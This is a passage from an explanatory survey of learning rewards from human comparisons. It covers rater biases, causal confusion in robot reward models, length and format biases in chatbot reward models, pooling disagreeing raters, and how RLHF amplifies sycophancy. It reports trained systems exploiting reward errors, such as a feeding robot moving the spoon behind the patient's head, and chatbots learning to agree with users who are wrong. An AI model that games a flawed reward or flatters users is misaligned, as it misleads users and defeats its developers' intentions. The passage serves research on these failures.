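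When two theories of a person's preferences make identical predictions, the choice between them still matters for a system that acts on the reward it infers, because a reward and its opposite call for opposite actions. In physics, the choice is harmless because, as the forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, either theory will do for making predictions.

In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and be judging the odds from the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be judging from his confident manner that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation. Watching her play other hands would help, but only someone who already makes assumptions about how people pursue their goals could draw a conclusion. Looking at how she reached the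 decision might also settle the matter, if the observer could tell what each part of her reasoning meant.

### Whether modest assumptions are enough

People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what counts as reasonable behaviour that do not come from observation alone. They hope a few such assumptions would allow a learner to infer the rest.

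*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that this is possible in a simple setting, where an emergency room doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The loss is c for treating a patient who is not having one and 1 − c for failing to treat a patient who is. A doctor who makes the best use of all the data treats a patient whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If such a doctor starts treating at 10%, they consider a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

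Only uncertain cases help to estimate a doctor's value of c, because every doctor would treat an obvious heart attack whatever their value. If patients' probabilities of having a heart attack are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

The method also works for some doctors who are systematically wrong. Suppose a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. Their decisions look erratic when compared with the probabilities that the full medical record would give, but they switch cleanly at c when compared with the probabilities based on those two readings alone. An observer who doesn't know which data the doctor ignores can still recover c under an additional technical condition, but halving the error can take four times as many decisions instead of twice as many.

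Laidlaw and Russell make the modest assumption that a correct decision is always better than a wrong one, which excludes the reversed values in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Their other assumptions are stronger. The doctor must make perfect use of whatever data they consider, and the observer must know the true probabilities. Assuming only that the doctor's decisions are nearly as good as possible would not be enough to determine c exactly.

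A more general proposal is to assume that people make the best use of limited time and mental effort, an idea called resource rationality. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests that this might avoid the ambiguity without a list of every known bias, which would always depend on what psychologists had discovered so far. Armstrong and Mindermann think this approach would be extremely difficult in practice. They also think that explaining biases as adaptations to an ancestral environment wrongly assumes that people have roughly the same goals as evolution.

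### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn how people plan instead of assuming a model of it. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people planned routes across a grid, then searched for the reward that would make the network reproduce each person's behaviour.

To get around the impossibility result, the researchers assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. In one version, the learner was also given the true reward for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks. In the other, it was given no rewards but started with a network trained to plan perfectly, on the assumption that people are close to rational. Without this starting point, the learned reward led to only 2.6% of the best possible score.

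The table averages the results over six types of simulated people, one unbiased and five with different biases, without and with random noise in their actions. The figures are percentages of the best possible score:

| Planner used by the learner | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on perfect planning | 87 | 47 |
| Network trained on noisy planning | 75 | 85 |
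| Network that learned from tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 |
| Network that learned without known rewards | 87 | 86 |
| Exact calculation that assumed perfect planning | 96 | 48 |

Shah and colleagues tested their methods only on simulated people. When the learner did not know whether people's choices were noisy, learning a model of how they planned was safer than assuming they planned perfectly. When the choices had no noise, learning the model did no better than assuming perfect planning, even though five of the six types of people were biased. An exact calculation that also assumed perfect planning did better still, so the network's inaccuracy did more harm than the wrong assumption about biases. Shah and colleagues recommend combining flexible learning with what is already known about human biases.

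People may also still be finding out what they like. Someone new to a film service might try several genres before settling on thrillers. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove that what an observer can infer about such a person's preferences depends on how the person learns. If the observer knows only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can identify their best option but not how much they like the others. If the person keeps choosing according to β while their estimates improve, the observer can recover the rewards up to a constant, because it can infer from continuing mistakes how much worse the other options are, as with Chan and colleagues' noisy chooser.

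*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) uses a language model to judge how likely each comparison label is to reflect a bias, and sets the rationality parameter β separately for each label. This improved the learned reward even when the language model detected biases imperfectly.

A lower β reduces the influence of a suspect label but does not correct its direction. If the learner in the opening example used β = 0.1 for every answer, 100 answers would mislead it as much as ten did at β = 1. The method therefore needs enough unbiased answers to outweigh the biased ones, and a judge that can distinguish between them. Deciding which answers are biased requires a normative assumption about what people really want, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* acknowledges that letting a language model overrule what people said could be paternalistic.

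## Rewards that fit the answers for the wrong reasons

A learner can learn the wrong reward even when the rater sees everything, has no biases and never misclicks. The answers only constrain the reward in the situations that the queries covered. Many reward functions usually fit those answers equally well but can differ in every other situation.

### Two features that always move together

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot that has to pick up a box big enough to store toys. Every query shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the user, who cares only about size, chooses the large red one. Suppose the user does so 90% of the time, and the reward of a box is one weight for being large plus another for being red. At β = 1 the two weights must add up to 2.2, but the answers don't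 determine how to divide that total:

| Weight for large | Weight for red | Predicted choice of large red over small blue | Predicted choice of large blue over small red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 90% | 50% |
| 0 | 2.2 | 90% | 10% |

More answers to the same query would only measure the total more precisely. How the total is divided between size and colour depends on details of the algorithm that have nothing to do with the user. For example, a penalty on large weights favours the equal split. But under the same penalty, if colour changes the robot's input twice as much as size does, the smallest weights that fit are 0.44 for size and 0.88 per unit of colour. The robot would then predict that the user prefers a small red box to a large blue one 79% of the time.

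Hwang and colleagues ran a version of this test with simulated cubes and error-free answers. After 1,000 comparisons, a reward network chose the right clip in 98% of unseen pairs with the usual colours, but in only 54% once the colours were swapped. A network that worked from camera images fell from 83% to 17%, far below chance, so it had mostly learned the colour. Researchers call this causal confusion, in which the learned reward depends on something that merely accompanies what the person cares about.

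### Three robots with accurate reward models

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) looked for the same problem in ordinary tasks, without a planted misleading cue. A simulated arm had to reach a target, feed a patient with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a patient's arm. To get both good and bad trajectories, the researchers ran a skilled policy and replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones. A program then compared every pair of trajectories using the true reward, so the comparisons contained no errors.

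The reward networks learned from 52,326 comparisons per task. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward:

| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned reward of the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
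| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column shows that the learned reward was higher for the worse policy in all three tasks. This rules out the explanation that reinforcement learning had simply failed to find good behaviour.

In nearly all of the feeding robot's recorded trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Let d be the spoon's position in centimeters relative to the mouth, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The true reward depends on the distance, so it contains −|d|, but the network learned something close to d. With the spoon 30 cm in front of the mouth, both equal −30, and at the mouth both are 0. They differ only once the spoon has passed the mouth. At 10 cm behind it, the true term is −10 and the learned one is +10, so the robot got a higher learned reward by moving the spoon behind the patient's head than by feeding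 the patient.

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Fast movement was very slightly correlated with high reward in the data, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. This weight hardly affects a comparison between two ordinary trajectories, but a policy can move the arm fast enough for the weight to matter. The network correctly scored a folded arm below a successful reach, but it scored a folded, spinning arm above both. The scratching robot turned the last part of its arm in circles near the itch.

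As the number of comparisons increased from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326, success at feeding rose from 6% to 44% to 60%, but success at scratching never exceeded about 1%. The largest set contains less data than its size suggests, because it consists of every possible pair of only 324 trajectories. In another task, making a simulated animal run, the learned reward ranked the two policies correctly once it had enough comparisons. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of that task's true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

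### What made the confusion worse

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time.

In the reaching task, the network received joint angles and speeds that did not affect the true reward. The policy improved as the researchers removed more of these inputs. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in the feeding task, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which does affect the true reward.

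Larger networks were not reliably better. Performance improved steadily with network size only in the feeding task, and only with the largest dataset. On the smallest datasets, larger networks tended to do worse.

**Label noise.** When the simulated rater followed the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, under 3% of the labels were wrong. Accuracy on unseen comparisons stayed high, but the policies became much worse, and adding more comparisons with the same share of errors seemed to worsen them further. Having the rater skip pairs of poor trajectories also did harm, although it had helped in the robot simulations by Lee and colleagues. One possible reason is that their learner kept receiving new clips from an improving policy, whereas here the skipped pairs were the main evidence about what bad behaviour looks like.

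**Missing inputs.** In another set of feeding runs, the policy succeeded 97% of the time when the reward network had information about the food and 4% when it did not. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the reward network needed the information even though the policy could do the task without it. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* suggests that a reward model could use past observations to estimate what it cannot observe, though the estimates depend on the learner's model of how the world changes.

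The network sometimes failed to learn a feature even when it had all the necessary inputs. A successful scratch depends on contact, movement since the last contact and limited force, all of which the network could have computed but did not. Performance improved sharply when the researchers added an input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred.

### Why accuracy on unseen comparisons misses the problem

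The unseen comparisons come from the same mixture of behaviour as the training data. If almost every spoon in the training set approaches from the front, so does almost every spoon in the test set, and the wrong reward passes the test. Reinforcement learning then changes the mixture by moving the policy towards whatever scores highest, including situations the comparisons never covered. This change in the data is called distribution shift.

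Tien and colleagues measured its effect with EPIC, a distance between two reward functions that is 0 when they are equivalent for choosing a policy. They calculated the distance from the true reward twice, first over the situations in the comparisons and then over those that arose while policies trained on the learned reward:

| Reward network | Distance in the comparisons | Distance during policy training |
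|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Feeding, labels without errors | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Feeding, noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |

In both pairs of rows, the network that scored better on the comparisons produced the worse policy. Accuracy on unseen comparisons was no better a guide to policy quality. Some models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5%.

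A policy can also perform well when the reward it was trained on is wrong. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets of recorded robot behaviour with zeros or a constant. On many tasks, policies trained on these datasets did at least as well as policies trained with the true reward, so success on those tasks is weak evidence that a learned reward is right.

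### What comparisons can determine

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions would remain possible after unlimited answers. Their setting has finitely many states and actions, and the rater follows the assumed human model exactly, judging by the total discounted reward of what is shown. The result depends on what the rater compares:

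| What the rater compares | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Clips of any length and starting point, with Bradley-Terry noise | Only the reward of impossible transitions |
| Complete trajectories from the usual starting states, with Bradley-Terry noise | Potential shaping, and the reward of transitions that can never be reached |
| Complete trajectories, without mistakes | All of the above and the scale of the reward, possibly more |

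Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state that has the same value in every starting state. Over a complete trajectory, the intermediate Φ terms cancel, leaving only the starting value. Every trajectory's total therefore shifts by the same amount, so the answers and the best policy stay the same.

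The theorem in the first row is encouraging, but it requires exact choice frequencies for every possible pair, including single steps compared with empty clips. It does not apply to the box example because the robot never asked for a comparison between a large blue box and a small red one, though it could have. The answers would have shown whether the choices depended on size or color.

The guarantees also weaken when the environment changes. A transition that was impossible during training may become possible later, and the comparisons place no limit on its reward. Learning from demonstrations is more vulnerable to such changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, a reward inferred from demonstrations can imply any expected value for that action. This result assumes that rewards may depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action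 itself.

A second line of theory concerns regret, here meaning how much true reward a trained policy loses compared with the best possible policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fluri and colleagues showed in 2025 that a limit on a reward model's expected error cannot in general guarantee low regret. This is because expected error is an average over the data. If the spoon is behind the head in one situation out of 1,000, and the learned reward is 40 too high there but correct everywhere else, the average error is only 0.04. But a policy that always moves the spoon behind the head encounters the full error of 40 every time.

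When the data cover every option, a small average error limits how bad the chosen option can be. Suppose there is a single choice among finitely many options, each option makes up at least a fraction p of the data, and the average error is ε. No option's error can then exceed ε/p, so the highest-scoring option is at most 2ε/p worse than the best one. With ε = 0.04 and p = 0.001, that limit is 80. The limit is therefore useful only if the average error is small compared with the rarest option's share of the data, and there is no limit if an option never appears. Language models are in roughly this position, because any dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the responses they could write.

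### Length and format in language models

A chatbot's reward model can learn to favor length and format instead of the quality of the answer. Thorough answers tend to be long, so the model can predict many human choices by counting words.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, separated such features by having a language model rewrite responses to differ mainly in one respect. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over five features, reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was over 50% for vague wording and for jargon, but only about 15% for lists, because people liked lists too.

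People's choices in the training data favored some of these features only slightly. When one of two responses contained jargon, people chose that response 54.4% of the time. Yet across the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

Newer models have the same weakness. For *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected real votes in which people preferred a response that was shorter and no more heavily formatted than the alternative. Five reward models agreed with only 33% of these votes on average, ranging from 20% to 51%. Because the researchers selected votes that went against the usual trend, this figure doesn't measure the models' general accuracy, and the votes probably include more than the usual share of mistakes. Even so, a reward model that ignored length and format would be unlikely to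 fall so far below 50%.

Training passes the bias on to the policy. Training a 4-billion-parameter policy with one of these reward models lengthened its average response from 274 to 331 words but barely changed an AI judge's quality score, from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10. Liu and colleagues then edited the reward model's last layer to make it less sensitive to length and similar features. Training with the edited version produced responses that averaged 285 words and scored 4.53. With a second policy, the edit shortened the responses but left quality unchanged.

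Correcting a reward model's length bias can also create the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using wrong answers of about 180 words and correct ones of either about 170 or about 480. An older model was much more likely to score the correct answer above the wrong one when the correct answer was long. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the length bias, were more likely to score the wrong answer higher when the correct one was long.

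Removing one shortcut may also lead the model to learn another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a penalty on length. Its responses shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but it also stated its answers more confidently, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had changed neither its confidence nor its trivia accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

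They also prove that no score calculated on a fixed test set can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or lowers the true reward, even if the tester knows the true reward. The outcome also depends on the policy that training starts from, which may be unrelated to the test set. They recommend training a policy on the corrected reward, or using best-of-N selection, and then measuring several features of the responses. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough reported results to show that the bias had been removed rather than moved elsewhere.

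### Covering more situations

The most direct remedy is data in which the confused features don't always occur together. In the cube experiment, the larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in two others. When a single image-based network learned all four tasks together, its accuracy at picking after the colour swap rose from 17% to 53%, without any new kind of feedback. More comparisons with the same colours helped only marginally.

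Good coverage does not require examples of the finished behaviour. Shin and colleagues trained a simulated robot on recordings of movement between random points. A person compared short segments of these recordings, and the robot learned to circle a maze anticlockwise, although no recording contained a full circle. Together, the segments covered the whole route, and the comparisons showed which direction was better. Of the query selection methods they tested, choosing queries on which several reward networks disagreed worked best.

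Active selection should in principle find the pairs that separate two explanations. If the learner assigns equal probability to "size matters" and "colour matters", choosing questions by information gain favours a comparison between a large blue box and a small red one. But this works only if the learner can represent both explanations and a suitable pair exists.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested this in small grid worlds. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops, so calm water coincides with reaching the goal. Choosing pairs by information gain or volume removal was often no better than the standard method. Their own method inserts each new trajectory into a ranked list, so a few answers imply comparisons with everything else on the list. It had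 the highest average on five of six tasks, but the evidence is weak because each task had only five runs. A wrong answer could also misplace a trajectory relative to many others.

Developers can create the missing pairs when the data is text. Bharadwaj and colleagues added rewritten responses to the training data, with the more verbose or vaguer version marked as worse. The reward model's disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models held up. The improvement is modest, and developers have to identify each feature before they can write pairs for it.

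### Asking for reasons

A user who says "because the box is larger" resolves the ambiguity at once. Hwang and colleagues use a language model to turn the reason into a direction in the space where the network represents trajectories. The reward then splits into a part along that direction and a remainder:

r = r_reason + r_rest

Training fits the Bradley-Terry model to r_reason alone and penalises any difference in r_rest between the two clips, so the model must explain the choice by the stated reason rather than by colour.

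When the network learned two cube tasks with reasons, its accuracy at picking after the colour swap was 82%, compared with 60% after the same training without them. Accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason. Reasons also made additional comparisons useful, and using 2,000 per task raised accuracy to 91%. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same general idea to criteria such as smooth and predictable movement, and reports that reason labels improved the learned reward.

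In the cube experiments, a program supplied every reason, and the reasons were always true, but people's reasons are less dependable. Some participants in Wu's choice-blindness study gave reasons for a response they had not chosen, and a method that relies on such reasons would learn from the wrong feature.

### New comparisons as the policy changes

If the policy reaches situations that the comparisons did not cover, researchers can collect new comparisons there. A rater who saw the spoon behind the patient's head would reject it immediately. Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training for this reason, and the endless volleys in Pong appeared when they collected them all at the start.

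Tien and colleagues also tried this remedy. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old ones, and continued training both the reward and the policy. The reward remained accurate on unseen comparisons, but the policies still performed poorly. They describe the test as preliminary, and each round included only a little further training, so it is weak evidence against the approach in general. But it shows that new comparisons don't reliably fix the problem. Each round may correct the latest exploit while leaving others that the policy can learn.

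They also trained a separate network to recognise unfamiliar situations and reduced the policy's reward for entering them, to keep it close to the situations in the comparisons. The results got worse because the policy found behaviour that exploited this second network's errors as well.

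## Combining answers from people who disagree

Chatbot developers usually fit one reward to many people's answers, as if a single person had given them all. The Bradley-Terry model then treats differences in what raters want as errors. More careful raters would not solve this, because each answer may already be right for the person who gave it.

### How much disagreement is about taste

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of chatbot responses. In 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, raters chose opposite responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs to find the causes. A pair could have more than one:

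| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt, with each response answering a different reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| How to word a refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response, which some raters missed or minded less | 14% | 24% |

Most of this is disagreement about what makes a good response. But the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, and some raters may have had no stable opinion, a problem Ghafouri and colleagues emphasise. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found a similar pattern in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, where annotators' stable tendencies mattered as well as the difficulty of the items.

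Replacing raters with an AI judge hides the disagreement. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 74% of the disputed pairs in MultiPref, about as often as in pairs where people agreed (73%).

### Ranking by average win rate

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an answer but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. The paper proves that if the data cover all pairs equally, the fitted reward ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others.

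The reason is that at the lowest loss, the model predicts as many wins for each option as the option actually had:

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a preferred to b)

Both sums run over all options b, and a counts as beating itself half the time. The left side rises with r(a), so an option with more wins must have a higher reward.

This also explains Xing's example of uneven attention, in which raters preferred A to B but the algorithm ranked B first. At ε = 0.4, A's average win rate is 60% and B's is 64%.

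### A mild preference against a severe harm

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose that 80% of users are richer, and that leaving the grant out of an answer is worth 1 to each of them. Leaving it out costs each of the other 20% a larger or smaller amount. At β = 1, the pooled answers are:

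| Cost to each low-income student | Average effect of leaving the grant out | Answers that favour leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | 64% |
| 4 | 0 | 59% |
| 20 | −3.2 | 58% |
| 200 | −39.2 | 58% |

The richer students' votes for leaving the grant out alone make up 58% of all answers, so the fitted reward will favour leaving it out however much this hurts the others. An answer records which option someone prefers but not how strongly, so once a group always answers the same way, greater harm to it cannot change its answers.

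Giving less weight to intense preferences is sometimes an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Averaging also requires measuring one person's loss and another's gain on a common scale, which comparisons don't provide.

Disagreement does not always distort the ranking. If people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every option, the Borda count generally ranks the options by average utility. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can recover that ranking in every case, even with unlimited comparisons.

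### How far pooled answers can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the possible loss. They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone answers according to the Bradley-Terry model with the same β. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. If each user answers only one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

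(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

This is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.00 at β = 10.

The proof uses a case in which pooled comparisons don't distinguish the best option from many others. For example, let β = 5, and suppose that 19.9% of users value option A at 1 and every other option at 0, while the remaining 80.1% value A at 0 and every other option at 0.1. When A is compared with another option, the minority almost always chooses A and the majority chooses against it 62% of the time, so the pooled answers split evenly. They also split evenly on every other pair, because each user values the other options equally. The algorithm therefore has no basis for picking A. If there are many options, it will probably pick one with an average utility of 0.080, about 2.5 times less than A's 0.199.

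Ordinary RLHF can do worse than this limit. Without a penalty for moving away from the base policy, its distortion is at most the square of the limit, or 6.4 at β = 5, but adding the penalty can make the distortion grow exponentially with β. This happens when most comparisons involve a response that the policy can almost never produce. The reward model then fits those comparisons accurately but can wrongly rank the responses that the policy does produce.

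In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced the exponential loss to this mismatch between the compared responses and the base policy. Without the mismatch, a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. Developers can therefore avoid the worst losses by collecting comparisons of the base policy's own responses.

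Asking each person the same question several times provides some of the missing information, because the split in their answers shows how strong their preference is. Aiyer and Shao (2026) proved in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that few repeats are enough to rank options by average utility. When the smallest difference between two options' averages halves, their best methods need only a fixed number of extra repeats per person, while a simpler method, which averages the utilities fitted to each person's answers, needs about four times as many repeats.

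Such data are scarce. Aiyer and Shao note that an early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, or fewer than three each on average. Their proof also treats repeated answers as independent, but people may remember what they said before. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that response times can also make up for the missing information, though the times may not reveal harms that raters overlook.

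### Majorities that go round in a circle

Pooled preferences can be inconsistent even if every person's preferences are consistent. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three responses:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A group of people can prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by a two-thirds majority. Each majority has log-odds of 0.69, which add up to 2.08 around the loop, but differences in reward around a loop must add up to zero. Each response wins half of its comparisons, so the algorithm gives all three the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair.

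*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if each person's ranking is drawn at random, such a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Real people agree more than random rankings would, so the result does not show how common cycles are in practice.

A larger reward model will not remove the cycles. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) split a reward model's error into two parts. The first comes from treating different responses as if they were the same, and it shrinks as the model's representation becomes more detailed. The second comes from majority preferences that no single reward function can fit, and it tends to grow as the model distinguishes more responses. On preference data about jokes and sushi, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate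 level of detail.

### Gaining influence by exaggerating

A rater who knows that developers will pool the answers can gain by answering dishonestly. Suppose nine raters compare every pair of four responses. Five prefer B to A, four prefer A to B, and all nine prefer A and B to C and D. If everyone is honest, B wins 23 of its 27 comparisons and A wins 22, so B gets the higher reward. If one of A's supporters falsely claims to prefer C and D to B, B wins only 21 and A gets the higher reward.

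Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that a single strategic rater can make an existing pooling method produce an almost worthless policy. In their example, the rater disagrees with everyone else and gains influence by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody.

A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k raters, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case, or 10% with ten raters. They rely on a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) focuses on random dictatorship, which picks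 one rater at random and follows that person's preferences.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that fits a separate reward to each rater and takes the median weight for each feature. If five raters' weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the mean and the median are both 3. If the last rater reports 50, the mean rises to 12 but the median stays at 3. The method leaves only a small incentive to lie and approaches the best policy as the numbers of raters and answers grow. This requires that any combination of feature values be achievable by some policy, which is often unrealistic. The median also stays at 3 if the last rater's true weight is 50, so the method limits the influence of honest raters with strong preferences too.

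These are worst-case results. Paid raters who will never use the model have little reason to plan their answers this way, but users have more reason to do so when their feedback trains a product they rely on.

### What each remedy gives up

There are three main alternatives to a single reward. A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response. A general preference model predicts the winner of each pair directly, without giving each response a score. Personal or group rewards allow different users to get different responses. They handle the two earlier examples differently:

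| Method | Pell Grant | Three-way cycle | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | Leaves the grant out | Scores all three equally | Strength of preference, and who holds it |
| Distributional reward | May flag the disagreement, but not the size of the harm | Scores all three equally | Some helpfulness, if it avoids disputed responses |
| General preference model | Leaves the grant out | Gives each response a third of the time | A score for each response, and strength of preference |
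| Personal or group rewards | Mentions the grant to those who need it | Gives each group its favourite | Users' privacy, and a common standard |

To test **distributional rewards**, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on an Anthropic dataset in which some labels reflect helpfulness and others harmlessness. They then compared the models on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. A distributional model did so for 32% when the researchers used each response's average score, but for only 13% when they used a score near the bottom of its predicted range. The distributional model's accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. The improvement therefore came from caution about disputed responses. Somebody has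 to decide how much caution is right, because too much could let any group block a response it strongly dislikes.

Zhang and colleagues used similar models to identify disputed pairs. Their models scored 0.58 to 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while ordinary reward models scored slightly below 0.5. The models are better at this task than ordinary reward models, but still too unreliable to replace asking several people.

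**General preference models** can represent cycles, as *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. Nash learning looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy that stays equally close to the base policy. In the cycle above, that means giving each response a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues proved that no other method can guarantee lower distortion from one answer per user. But Nash learning still judges responses by how often people prefer them, so a mild majority preference can outweigh a severe harm. In the Pell Grant example, it would always leave the grant out.

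**Personalisation** can do better because it doesn't have to find one response for everybody. A robot that learns from its only user is personalised automatically. For chatbots, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) introduces a method that learns one policy for many overlapping groups, such as students, parents and people on low incomes. Training a separate policy for every combination of ten groups could require 1,024 policies, each with little data. The new method needs only slightly more data as the number of groups grows, though the sample must still include enough members of small groups.

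The test of the new method used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. For the worst-served group, the best single choice would have been 8% better than the new method's result and 28% better than Nash learning's. The new method can guarantee more than Nash learning only when people's groups predict what they want.

The system also has to know which groups a user belongs to, or have a profile of that user. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can use such profiles. In each pair of responses, one follows a user's personal criteria and the other violates them. A high score would not settle disputes about refusals, because a user who wants help harming someone will prefer the response that complies, and that user's reward does not include the preferences of the person harmed.

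## How training against the learned reward magnifies its errors

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief and asks a chatbot for its opinion. The base policy is as likely to agree as to correct the user, and raters prefer the agreeable but wrong answer 55% of the time. At β = 1, this implies a reward gap of only 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by exp(0.2λ), where λ is the optimisation strength:

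| Optimisation strength | Agrees, starting from 50% | Agrees, starting from 10% | Agrees, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 55% | 12% | 1.2% |
| λ = 5 | 73% | 23% | 2.7% |
| λ = 20 | 98% | 86% | 36% |

The raters were nearly indifferent, but at λ = 20 a policy that started with even odds of correcting the user almost never does so. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them when they are wrong.

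### Which behaviours grow

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general formula for such changes. Let g be 1 if a response shows some behaviour and 0 if it does not. For a given prompt, the probability of the behaviour changes by

Cov(g, exp(λr)) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(λr), and both Z and the covariance refer to responses from the base policy. The derivation takes one step. Training reweights each response by exp(λr)/Z, so the new probability is the average of g × exp(λr)/Z, and subtracting the old probability leaves the covariance divided by Z.

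The behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when it goes together with a high exponentiated reward. It could be sycophancy, needless length or an error that raters cannot see. If p is the behaviour's probability under the base policy, the change also equals

p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

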